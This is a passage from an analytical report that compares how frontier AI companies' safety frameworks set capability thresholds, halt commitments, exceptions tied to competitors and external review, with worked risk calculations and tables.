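OpenAI's model Astra may have reached the company's Critical tier in the summer of 2026. Google DeepMind has only one cyber tier, and Anterola and colleagues consider the harm it describes close to that in OpenAI's High tier.

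Anthropic listed cyber operations in version 2.2 of its policy but wrote that the exact threshold and safeguards were "not clear at present". Anterola and colleagues found that version 3.0 dropped the category without settling either, and version 3.4 has not restored it. That version's four thresholds cover known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. However, Anthropic's separate legal framework has tiers for cyber offence. In June 2026, the company also proposed legal duties for developers to test for four catastrophic risks, including offensive cyber operations (Anthropic, 2026). "No cyber threshold" is therefore the right code for the voluntary policy but not for the company as a whole.

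### One test result under three rules

OpenAI defines its cyber thresholds by what a model can do (a capability trigger), while Google DeepMind defines its threshold by the harm that would follow (an outcome trigger). A model can meet one kind of threshold without meeting the other, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, is an example.

Britain's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) tests models on a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to attack. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in six of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, completed it in two of ten, and Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6 never completed it.

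Under OpenAI's rule, Mythos Preview probably crosses the High threshold, because it can carry out a complete attack by itself. The only doubt is whether the simulated network counts as "reasonably hardened". OpenAI classified the weaker GPT-5.5 as High, added safeguards, and set up a trusted access programme.

To apply its rule, Google DeepMind would need, as well as the test result, estimates of how many attackers could use the model, how often they would succeed against real defences, and how much damage they would do. If only vetted defenders had access, the additional harm might be small.

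Anthropic's voluntary policy has no cyber threshold. Its policy therefore differs from OpenAI's in what it required, but that does not show that Anthropic was less cautious, since it limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability.

Outsiders can check a capability trigger more easily than an outcome trigger because they can repeat the test. An outcome trigger is closer to what people fear and accounts for who can use the model, but it depends on the developer's own estimates. If Google DeepMind judged that a model fell below its threshold, outsiders would need to see those estimates before they could object.

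### Thresholds for automated AI research

OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is one of the few that include a number. A model can cross it by being a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or by producing a generational improvement in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI's example is a step like the one from its model o1 to o3 in four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. The faster pace must last "several months". The terms "generational" and "several months" leave some room for interpretation, but the rule specifies a rate, a baseline year and a minimum duration.

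There are also two ways to cross Anthropic's threshold. The first is for models to become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is for the rate of AI progress to double, with automation plausibly a substantial cause. Since version 3.4, the doubled rate must be measured against both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions and the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three generations of models.

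Version 3.4 also addresses the case where progress from other sources slows and AI tools make up the difference, so the overall pace stays the same. Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, even if progress were dramatically faster than it would have been without the tools. It wants the threshold to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, and does not consider a constant pace strong evidence of that. Someone worried about how much research humans still control might want the threshold to cover this case.

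Anthropic admits that its threshold, even with a number, "has proven difficult to operationalize". In February 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Google DeepMind's threshold is vaguer, because it refers only to AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

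### Translating thresholds into expected harm

To compare capability triggers with outcome triggers, Anterola and colleagues convert both into expected harm. For each type of attack j, they multiply three numbers:

E[Hⱼ] = Nⱼ × Pⱼ × hⱼ

N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from each success. The model's contribution is the expected harm with the model minus the expected harm without it, added up over all types of attack.

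For ransomware and similar attacks on large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI. Half succeed, and each success costs $4 million:

50,000 × 0.5 × $4 million = $100 billion

A model like Mythos Preview then adds 10 per cent more attempts, of which 60 per cent succeed:

5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion

The study estimates that ten types of attack would together cause $67.9 billion of additional harm a year if the public can use the model. It multiplies this figure by a factor for how much access attackers have, so the total falls to $0.32 billion if only vetted users can use the model and doubles to $135.8 billion if the developer publishes the model's weights. The same model would therefore be well above or below a limit of $1 billion a year, depending on how the developer released it.

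Anterola and colleagues chose most of these inputs to illustrate the method and warn against using them for release decisions. They set the attack figures so that the baseline added up to $500 billion, an outside estimate of annual cybercrime damage with a 90 per cent range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The access factors have no source. Two ways of estimating the success rate against company networks gave 60 per cent and 8.4 per cent, and the researchers do not resolve the difference. They also leave out any help that AI gives defenders.

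The ransomware calculation contains another large assumption, that AI improves the odds only for the extra attempts. If the existing 50,000 attempts also succeeded 60 per cent of the time, this one type of attack would add $32 billion instead of $12 billion:

(55,000 × 0.6 × $4 million) − $100 billion = $32 billion

The $1 billion limit from California's SB 53 is also an imperfect fit, because it applies to a single incident and the study's figures are annual totals. About 73 per cent of the additional harm comes from common crimes such as phishing, few of which would be catastrophic.

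So the dollar figures are of little use to a regulator, but the formula could still improve an outcome trigger. If Google DeepMind published its estimates of N, P and h, along with the total it counts as "severe scale", critics could dispute each number separately.

### Attempts at a common minimum

In each of three domains, the study looks for a minimum trigger that every company would share, though any company could set a stricter one.

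| Domain | Proposed floor | Why it is or isn't ready |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | The model sometimes completes the whole simulated attack | A suitable test exists |
| Automated AI research | Progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months | Benchmark scores allow a rough calculation |
| Biological weapons | None | No suitable test, and no past attacks to calibrate estimates |

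**Cyberattacks.** A model would need stronger safeguards once it completed the attack within a budget of 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. This floor doesn't depend on the dollar estimates. Models keep doing better as they get more tokens, so without a fixed budget a developer could avoid the safeguards by stopping the test early. The study also proposes higher thresholds for models that can find vulnerabilities or break into well-defended systems by themselves.

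To guard against a single lucky run, the study requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But it uses Clopper-Pearson intervals, whose lower end is above zero after any success, so one success in ten attempts would be enough. Requiring the lower end to exceed 5 per cent would give real protection. The lower end of a 95 per cent interval is about 3 per cent for GPT-5.5, which succeeded twice, and about 26 per cent for Mythos Preview, which succeeded six times, so only Mythos Preview would cross the threshold. Anterola and colleagues rejected a cut-off of this kind because somebody would have to justify the number chosen.

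Ten attempts can also miss a capable model, since one that succeeds 10 per cent of the time has a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰) of failing all ten. The floor therefore needs a fixed number of attempts, probably more than ten.

**Automated AI research.** Here the study reconciles OpenAI's fivefold rate with Anthropic's doubling by comparing the extra progress each implies. A doubled rate for a year produces 12 months of extra progress at the normal pace. A fivefold rate for m months produces 4m months of extra progress, so the two are equal when:

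4m = 12, or m = 3

This works if "several months" means three and both companies start from the same normal rate. The study uses the fivefold rate for its floor because reaching that rate requires a more capable model, which should make the floor acceptable to all three companies. Google DeepMind's wording also fits, but it contains no number, so it would fit almost any rate.

The study then applies the floor to Mythos Preview, using a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Mythos Preview scored 161, and Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 145 about 134 days earlier:

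(161 − 145) / 134 × 365 = 43.6 points a year

The earlier trend was 16.4 points a year, so progress was about 2.7 times faster, well short of five. It was, however, more than twice as fast. If that pace lasted a year and automation was a substantial cause, it could meet a doubling rule like Anthropic's without ever reaching the floor. Anthropic could then relax its own rule from two to five and still meet the common minimum, which would be downward convergence. (The study used the wording of version 3.2, and version 3.4 has since made the comparison more demanding.)

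The formula doesn't give a number for biological weapons because researchers can't observe any of its three terms: how often people would try an attack, how often they would succeed and how many would die. There have been almost no sophisticated biological attacks in modern times, so estimates of all three rest on expert judgement. Cybercrime happens constantly, so researchers can check their estimates of it against breach reports and simulated attacks.

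Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages: planning, acquiring materials, enhancing the agent, formulating it, delivering it and avoiding detection. The overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Most existing tests cover planning and parts of enhancement. On one test of practical virology, leading models score about 52 per cent and human experts about 22 per cent. But developers have no agreed tests for formulation or delivery, where laboratory skill and physical obstacles matter most.

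Anthropic's trials of how much a model improves people's written plans come closest to testing the whole process. Claude Opus 4 raised scores by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just under the warning level of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and Anthropic reported no confidence intervals, so if the law had set a threshold at 2, random variation might have determined whether a model crossed it. Outsiders also cannot repeat the trials.

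Under the study's preferred rule, a model would cross the floor if experts' estimates, combined in a simulation, showed that it raised the chance of a successful attack by some preset factor, such as two. Only improvements in acquisition, formulation or delivery would count, because the study holds that better planning would not change the overall chance. This reasoning is shaky, because when the probabilities of each stage are multiplied, doubling any one of them doubles the overall chance. A better argument is that twice a tiny chance may still be tiny, but that favours a limit on expected harm over one on the factor of increase.

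### Should thresholds be numerical?

Most frameworks describe their thresholds in words. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve frameworks they assessed below 25 per cent for defining how much risk the company will tolerate. They found that thresholds often used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions for them.

Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds as more flexible while understanding of the risks is still developing. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped setting its tests in advance. It argued more specifically that a predefined test can miss a new danger or flag one too early, and that the most accurate tests were changing too often for the board to approve each one.

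Experience since then partly supports them. Leading models now solve about 93 per cent of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and have reached the ceiling on a set of long-form questions about biological threats. A threshold tied to either would no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a merely capable one. A developer can also set a precise threshold on the wrong measure, as xAI did with its limit on how often a model answers restricted questions.

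The main objection is that outsiders can't audit a threshold without knowing what result would cross it. Companies often rely on private tests, so a company can adopt a weaker trigger while claiming to match its competitors' commitments. Anterola and colleagues fear this would pressure stricter companies to follow. Stelling and colleagues add that an explicit limit would make any later weakening visible. Anthropic accepts part of the criticism. It acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good risk assessment, and would like third parties to judge whether developers' arguments are adequate.

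The law also sets no single standard for how precisely a framework must define dangerous capabilities. The EU Code calls for signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. California's SB 53 lets developers decide how precise to be.

A threshold can be checked even if it is not a number. "Completes the whole attack in an independent test" contains no percentage, but two observers would usually agree on whether it had happened. A developer could define the danger in words and publish a dated list of its current tests and the results that would count as crossing the threshold. When a test became too easy, the developer could replace it and run both versions on the same model, so outsiders could see whether the new test was more lenient. For biology, where publishing the questions might be dangerous, the developer could give the list to an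 outside auditor instead.

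## Comparing commitments to halt and exceptions for competitors

A developer gives up little by crossing a capability threshold if its safeguards are ready. A halt clause covers the harder case, in which they aren't. In December 2025, METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and for halting development in eight, or six on the stricter reading used earlier. Companies with such clauses can still differ in what they would stop and when, and some make that depend on what their competitors do.

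### Six questions to ask of a halt clause

For each clause, the analyst should record:

- the trigger, meaning what has to happen before the clause applies
- the act it stops, which may be training, use inside the company, or release
- the verb, such as "will" or "may"
- who decides that the clause applies
- what allows the work to resume
- any exceptions

OpenAI's clause on its Critical cyber threshold shows why the comparison needs a separate question about when development can resume. OpenAI commits to "halt further development" until it has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, which is easier than building them. Elsewhere, the framework requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk while a Critical model is in development, so OpenAI could not resume on that basis alone. But a coder who read only the halt clause would conclude that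 a written specification is enough to end the halt.

OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, so the clause was probably a placeholder. In August 2026, with Astra possibly at that level, the company was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The clause itself calls for somebody to write the missing standard, although the timing of the rewrite looks suspicious. The new version will be consistent with the old one if it specifies the Critical safeguards, but weaker if it only drops the halt.

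A framework can halt different activities at different thresholds. OpenAI's High tier mainly restricts release, but for cyber capabilities it also requires safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale use inside the company. Coding this tier as "halts deployment" would miss the requirement for internal use.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, in force from May 2025 to February 2026, set separate conditions for withdrawing a model, deleting its weights and pausing training. If a model needed the ASL-3 safeguards and Anthropic could not provide them immediately, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the policy) could approve temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If those failed, Anthropic would withdraw the model from users or, if the problem was security, delete its weights. It would also pause training of any model at least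 as capable until the security standard was in place. A lack of deployment safeguards alone would not pause training, because those safeguards do not affect whether someone can steal the weights.

### The clauses side by side

The table covers the first three questions and the fifth. The rows for Anthropic and OpenAI use their newest identifiable policies. The other rows use wording that METR had collected by December 2025. Google DeepMind and Meta have since replaced those versions, and the other companies may have too.

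| Developer and version | Trigger | What stops | Binding words | What ends the halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 3.4 | A model crosses the automated-research threshold, and Anthropic either has a clear lead or has rivals with strong safeguards | Development and deployment, "as needed" | "Will delay" | A strong safety argument or the loss of the lead; in the second case, matching the rivals |
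| OpenAI, 2 | A model reaches Critical | Further development | "Halt" | Specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 | Risk is no longer acceptable, judged by example criteria | Further development, by implication | None | Acceptable risk, by implication |
| Meta, 1.1 | A model reaches the critical risk threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Development | "Will stop" | Not stated in the clause |
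| Microsoft | A risk that Microsoft cannot sufficiently mitigate | Development and deployment | "Will pause" | Adequate mitigation |
| G42 | G42 cannot achieve the necessary level of security | Development | "Must be paused" | Adequate security, by implication |
| Amazon | A model crosses a critical threshold without appropriate safeguards | Deployment | "Will not deploy" | Appropriate safeguards |
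| xAI | A model answers one in twenty or more restricted questions on biology and chemistry | Release, by implication | None | A passing result, by implication |

The texts are less clear about who decides. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. At OpenAI, the leadership makes it on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group, which is supposed to keep its recommendations as targeted and "non-disruptive" as possible. That favours restrictions short of a full halt. Google DeepMind refers to an "appropriate governance function". For most companies, Stelling and colleagues found it unclear who has the final decision or a veto.

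To see how far the clauses differ in practice, suppose tests find that a model gives novices serious help with a known biological weapon. The model's weights are well protected, but users can easily bypass its refusals, and the company has no quick fix.

Microsoft would have to pause both development and deployment. Amazon would have to hold back the release but could keep training, and roughly the same would apply to OpenAI because this is a High capability. G42's commitment to pause development would not apply because its security is adequate. Meta would have to stop development if the model "uniquely" enabled a catastrophic attack. Anthropic's two commitments to delay would not apply because they cover only models that can automate AI research. Anthropic says in its policy that it will maintain its existing protections against biological misuse, but it no longer says that it will halt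 if they fail.

If the model reliably refuses harmful requests but its weights are easy to steal, G42 would have to pause development, while Amazon's clause would still affect only deployment. Two companies can therefore both have a halt commitment without ever being required to stop the same work at the same time.

### Why METR's count looks better than SaferAI's scores

SaferAI's study scores each framework's policy for putting development or deployment on hold (criterion 2.2.4). No framework scores above 50 per cent, and eight of the twelve score 25 per cent or below. METR reviewed the same generation of documents and found that eleven of twelve contain a condition for halting development or deployment.

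The two results are compatible because the researchers asked different questions. METR looked for a passage that sets a condition for halting. Stelling and colleagues start from a chain of requirements, in which a company should define a measurable level of danger, then a measurable level of protection to match it, and should pause if it can't reach that protection. On this view, a halt clause is worth little if the company never said how good the protection had to be.

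That probably explains why plainly worded promises don't score higher. Microsoft and G42 both use unambiguous verbs, yet neither scores above 50 per cent. Microsoft decides for itself whether it has "sufficiently" mitigated a risk, and the clause gives outsiders no basis for disputing its decision. G42 ties its pause to security levels, which is more precise, but it has not finished describing the highest of them.

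xAI has the opposite mixture. Its release criterion contains a number that anyone could check if they had the test, but METR also quotes the company describing its thresholds and procedures as ones it "may utilize". METR's count gives xAI and Microsoft the same code for halting deployment. A percentage scale can separate them, but it can also let xAI's numerical detail make up for its missing promise. A study of halting should therefore publish the verb and the precision of the trigger as separate codes. For this purpose the verb comes first, since a precise threshold that the company may ignore is closer to a description than a commitment.

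### How Anthropic's promise became conditional

The pause commitment in Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, remained in the next three revisions. The October 2024 version kept the general commitment not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards, and version 2.2 had the detailed rules described above.

Version 3.0 replaced this promise in February 2026. Anthropic moved its commitments on delay into an appendix on competitors, which has been part of every version since. Anthropic's version 3.4 sets out three scenarios:

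| Scenario | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that all competitors with such a model, now or soon, can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay as needed until it can |
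| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything |

"Highly capable" means that a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. The table leaves a large gap between the first two scenarios. Neither commitment to delay applies if Anthropic is level with its competitors and at least one of them is careless, which is roughly the situation people worry about most. Anthropic would then rely on its own judgement. Since version 3.1, the policy has made clear that the company may pause in cases the appendix doesn't cover, and in version 3.4 the company says it "would strongly consider" doing so.

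People disagree about how big a change this was. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky argues that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. He concedes that readers could easily get the impression of a company "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A commenter in the discussion replied that Anthropic could have said directly that the policy was conditional on others' conduct, and called the move from unconditional to conditional "massive".

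The layout of version 2.2 partly supports both accounts. The exception for competitors was in a footnote to the paragraph on how Anthropic changes its policy, two pages after the halt clause. Someone who read only the halt clause, however carefully, would reasonably have taken it as unconditional. Coders should search the whole document for exceptions, including footnotes, before they score a halt.

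The change also exposes a weakness in the four-point scale for single clauses. Version 2.2 scores 2, with points for its verb and its specific actions. It loses the other two because outsiders couldn't check the trigger and because of the footnote. Version 3.4 loses the same two points, and a strict coder would deduct a third because "as needed" leaves the action open, so it scores 1 or 2. The score falls by at most one point, yet the old clause covered every model that needed safeguards Anthropic didn't have, while the new one covers only models that automate research in two scenarios. The scale measures how firm a promise is where it applies, so the analyst also needs to record how often it would apply. The analyst could do this by checking each clause against a fixed set of imaginary test results, like the two above.

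### What the texts say about competitors

Some passages about rivals allow a company to do less than its framework otherwise requires. Others are only comments that one company can't make the world safe by itself. A passage is an exception if deleting it would require the company to keep a safeguard it could otherwise relax, and a comment if deleting it would leave the company's duties unchanged.

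| Text | Relevant conduct by a rival | Effect | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2 | Developing or releasing a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI could adjust the safeguards it requires in that area | No meaningful rise in overall risk; public acknowledgement; safeguards stay more protective than the rival's, with information to prove it |
| Anthropic, 2.2 | Passing a threshold, or being about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posing a serious risk to the world | Anthropic "might decide to lower" its required safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own; press the US government to regulate |
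| Anthropic, 3.4 | Contributing to a high level of risk across the industry | Anthropic may justify going ahead partly because its own systems add relatively little | Publish an analysis; get approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if the argument plays a major role |
| Meta, 1.1 | Already offering the same dangerous ability, on one reading of "uniquely enable" | The model doesn't reach the threshold | None in the threshold |
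| Google DeepMind, 2.0 | Not adopting similar protocols | Google DeepMind's own adoption may depend on it | None in the statement |

OpenAI's provision and the footnote in Anthropic's version 2.2 are exceptions, because both companies set a standard and then say when they could go below it. OpenAI's is more restrictive because it requires the company to stay more protective than the rival whose conduct it cites. Anthropic's footnote set no such minimum. METR's original proposal made the exception a last resort, but neither company's text did.

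Anthropic needs an exception less in version 3.4 of its policy because it promises less. The old policy aimed to reduce the risk from Anthropic's models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The new one separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. However, the new policy requires more disclosure than before when Anthropic relies on comparisons with rivals. The published analysis must cover how Anthropic's capabilities and safeguards compare with theirs, how the comparison affected the decision, the benefits of continuing, and what Anthropic did to warn the public and encourage regulation. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total risk.

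In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind observed that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless the whole field applies them. That remark doesn't affect the company's commitments, but the company added that its adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. This is potentially the broadest exception of the five, because it covers the protocols in general and doesn't specify how the company would decide or whom it would tell.

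Meta's wording works differently because, on the reading in the table, a rival's release could keep a model below the threshold altogether. Meta would not have to announce that it was relaxing its commitments, since formally they would not have changed. A baseline fixed to what was available in the past, such as OpenAI's for biology, avoids this problem because competitors' later releases cannot change it.

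OpenAI can also take competitors into account without invoking its exception. When its Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient for a release, it considers, among other factors, the "baseline risk from other deployments", including what is publicly known about rivals' safeguards. This is part of the ordinary decision, outside the section on exceptions, and the three conditions don't apply to it. A rival's weak safeguards could therefore influence a release, and it would be hard for outsiders to tell whether this had happened.

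The texts also differ in what they require when evidence about rivals is unclear. OpenAI can use its exception only if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer lacks comparable safeguards. Without that confirmation, its original standard stands. Under Anthropic's appendix, the duty to delay begins only with clear evidence that Anthropic is ahead or strong evidence that its rivals are careful, so Anthropic has no duty to delay when the evidence is unclear. Companies keep most of their security and training secret, so the evidence is usually unclear, and this difference may matter more than anything else in the table.

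### The case for an exception

Anthropic argues that the world's safety depends on all developers together. If one pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said it hadn't made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", in an interview quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

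A small calculation shows when the argument holds for a release. Let r be the risk per user from the careful company's model, R the risk per user from a careless rival's, and s the share of the careful company's users who would switch to that rival. If the careful company has N users, withdrawing its model changes total risk by:

N × (s × R − r)

The total risk falls only if s is less than r/R. If the rival's model is four times as dangerous per user, withdrawing a model reduces the total only if fewer than a quarter of its users switch to the rival. If half switch, the total rises.

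This gives limited support to the argument for exceptions. The relevant users are would-be attackers, who may be more willing to switch than ordinary customers. The company also has to estimate R, and it has an interest in believing that its rivals are careless. Finally, the formula covers only misuse after release. If a company stops training, the model it would have built can't be stolen or misbehave on the company's own computers, and a rival that takes its customers doesn't automatically take on those risks.

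The formula also assumes that everyone else's behaviour stays fixed. A halt by a leading company might slow rivals that learn from its releases, and it might persuade a government that the danger is real. The formula also omits a possible drawback of halting, Anthropic's point about losing influence. No source gives a good way to quantify these effects, so a regulator should be suspicious of anyone who is certain that a lone halt helps or that it is useless.

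### How one exception can lead to the next

Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards weaken collectively over time. Each company may be right that relaxing its own standards adds little risk, but the combined increase may still be large.

Three hypothetical companies, A, B and C, each contribute 10 units of risk a year while meeting their own standards. Each has a clause that lets it relax its safeguards if doing so adds less than 10 per cent to the industry's total risk at that moment. A may use its clause only once both rivals have weaker safeguards, while B may do so once either rival does. C needs only to show that the industry's total risk is already high.

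C then releases a model with poor safeguards, in breach of its own standard, and its contribution jumps to 100.

| Event | A | B | C | Total | Rise on the previous line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C releases its model | 10 | 10 | 100 | 120 | – |
| B relaxes because C has | 10 | 21 | 100 | 131 | 9.2% |
| A relaxes because B and C have | 22 | 21 | 100 | 143 | 9.2% |
| C relaxes again because total risk is high | 22 | 21 | 114 | 157 | 9.8% |

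After C's first release, no company adds as much as 10 per cent in a single step, but the total rises by 31 per cent. C's carelessness also allows larger steps later, because the allowance is 10 per cent of a total that has grown. B could now add another 15 units.

OpenAI's conditions would block part of this sequence. Its rule about staying more protective than the other developer would stop C's second step, since C is already the least careful, but A and B could keep lowering their standards until they were only slightly safer than C. If all three companies had OpenAI's clause, the worst standard would stop falling, but the others would converge downward towards it while every company followed its framework.

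Whether a change meets the other condition, that it must not "meaningfully increase" overall risk, depends on the baseline OpenAI uses. All the steps pass if each is compared with the total just before it, as in the table. If the baseline is instead the total before anyone used an exception, which was 120, the limit is 132, so B's step passes and A's fails. A framework could close most of the gap by always using that earlier baseline and by ending each exception when the rival restores its safeguards.

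The result would be different under Anthropic's present appendix, because its second scenario requires strong evidence about all relevant competitors. C alone would release Anthropic from the duty to match the others, even if A and B were exemplary. If A, B and C all had the same appendix and none had a clear lead, they would be bound to act carefully only while they could all see that the others were doing so. This arrangement can maintain standards or let them fall, and Anthropic presents it as a way to avoid an accidental race to the bottom. It depends heavily on outsiders' ability to verify safeguards, which few companies now allow.

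Conditional promises still have an advantage over absolute ones. A company facing a careless rival is likely to revise an absolute promise, as Anthropic did, perhaps in a hurry. An exception written in advance can at least require a public statement and a minimum standard. The objection is strongest against exceptions that require neither, such as Google DeepMind's statement and the less demanding interpretation of Meta's threshold.

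### The calls for a slower pace in September 2026

By September 2026, company leaders were publicly discussing a slower pace. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered calls for pacing by supporting safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards. Altman also said that pacing does not mean stopping innovation. His response moved the discussion towards possible joint action by companies, which is also where the argument over exceptions leads, but he did not say at what point anyone would halt.

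OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". An ordinary halt clause lets training continue until a test reveals a danger. Under this proposal, training could continue only with a justification, so a weak or missing test would count against continuing. If OpenAI adopted this as a rule, it would be stricter than any clause in the table of eight companies, but the proposal is not yet binding. OpenAI called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

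The Joint Commitment, which six companies signed at the White House the following day, contains no duty to halt.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* has since called for collective action among developers, combined with government measures to change incentives and help with monitoring. It said concrete proposals on pacing would follow soon. In a separate policy statement, OpenAI promised to advocate for international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop", which is a much weaker commitment than promising to follow a rule.

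On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which offers a starting point for shared standards. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, quotes its two principles: there should be "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive capability threshold. Downes calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is fairer as a description of the first principle, because an evolving limit restrains nobody until someone specifies its current level and who may change it. It is too harsh on the second, which has the same structure as a halt clause and would apply to rivals as well.

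The newest identifiable frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all predate the calls, so they can't reflect any of this. OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the company's practices from training to release as of November, but OpenAI can change those practices without revising its framework. Of the eight frameworks, only Meta's version 2.1, from October, is known to be recent enough to reflect the calls, so comparing its halt clause with the one in version 2 would be the first way to look for an effect.

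## Comparing provisions for external review

Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals and OpenAI's exception for careless ones both depend on knowing what safeguards other companies have. Companies keep most of that secret, so rivals and regulators need someone who can inspect the safeguards and report on them. Several frameworks give outsiders a role, but the roles differ so much that coding them all as "external review" would be little more informative than METR's accountability element, which a company can satisfy with internal oversight alone.

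### Four kinds of outside scrutiny

The analyst should code four kinds of review separately:

- expert advice, in which an outsider gives an opinion, for example on whether a set of safeguards is good enough for a release
- outside testing, in which evaluators work with the model to find out what it can do
- an audit of security or safeguards, which checks whether the protections exist and hold up
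- a compliance review, which checks whether the company did what its framework says

A good result in one kind of external review is weak evidence of a good result in the others. Outside testers might find that a model can't help anyone build a weapon, even though the company skipped two of the tests it had promised to run itself. A compliance reviewer would report the skipped tests but would not assess the model.

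For each kind of external review, the analyst should ask who chooses the reviewer, what the reviewer can see, whether the review is mandatory, who may publish the findings, and what the company must do if the findings are bad. OpenAI's legal framework of May 2026 touches on all four kinds but leaves many of these questions unanswered.

| | Expert advice | Outside testing | Security audit | Compliance review |
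|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewer? | OpenAI | OpenAI | Not stated | OpenAI names no outside reviewer |
| What can the reviewer see? | Not stated | Not stated | Security controls | Not stated |
| Does it have to happen? | No ("may solicit") | No ("may include") | OpenAI describes it as current practice | Yes, yearly, but OpenAI does it |
| May the reviewer publish? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | No outside reviewer |
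| What follows a bad finding? | The Safety Advisory Group can take the opinion into account | It counts towards a "holistic judgment" | Not stated | A plan to fix breaches of the EU Code |

The clauses on advice and testing have no binding verb, so they score at most 1 out of 4 for commitment strength. They may still satisfy California's law, which requires a developer only to describe its approach to using third parties. The security clause is more specific because it names two established kinds of outside assessment, SOC 2 Type II audits and ISO 27001 certification. OpenAI wrote this clause as a description of what it does, not as a promise, but it may still bind the company because the same law requires a developer to follow its published framework.

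OpenAI uses its firmest wording, "will complete", for the yearly assessment, which is the one assessment that doesn't have to involve anyone outside the company. The first is due by 1 January 2027, counting from the date California's law took effect, and OpenAI hasn't promised to publish it.

### SaferAI's scores for external audit

Stelling and colleagues found bigger differences between companies on external audit than on most other subjects. G42 scores 90 per cent, Anthropic 75 and OpenAI 50, while several companies score 10, which is the score SaferAI gives for a bare mention. All twelve companies score zero on a separate criterion, whether outside evaluators can report their findings without company interference.

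G42 and Anthropic lead because they promised compliance reviews. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) also identifies these two companies as the ones that had committed to such reviews. Anthropic's score applies to version 2.2 of its policy, which limited the review to procedure. The reviewer could check whether Anthropic had written up its test results before a release, but not whether it had drawn the right conclusion from them. G42's score is less reliable because SaferAI helped write the framework, as mentioned earlier. Still, G42's promise of a yearly external review is clear enough that other scorers would probably rate it highly too, though perhaps not above Anthropic's.

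The row of zeros matters more than the ranking because a company can improve its audit clause by copying G42's, but no framework of that generation has a clause that lets evaluators report freely. Evaluators may still have had that freedom in practice, under contracts that the public can't see.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can now approve the choice of outside reviewers, so management no longer decides alone. Version 3.4 of the company's policy also requires it to disclose when it redacts a public risk report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists redaction and review among the policy changes since the previous report. It also includes Claude's own review of the misalignment assessment, which a coder should not count as external, whatever its quality.

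These changes make the 75 per cent score out of date, but it is unclear whether a new score would be higher. The old score was given mainly for a promise to have compliance checked, whereas the changes affect who does the review and what readers learn.

### What a compliance review would involve

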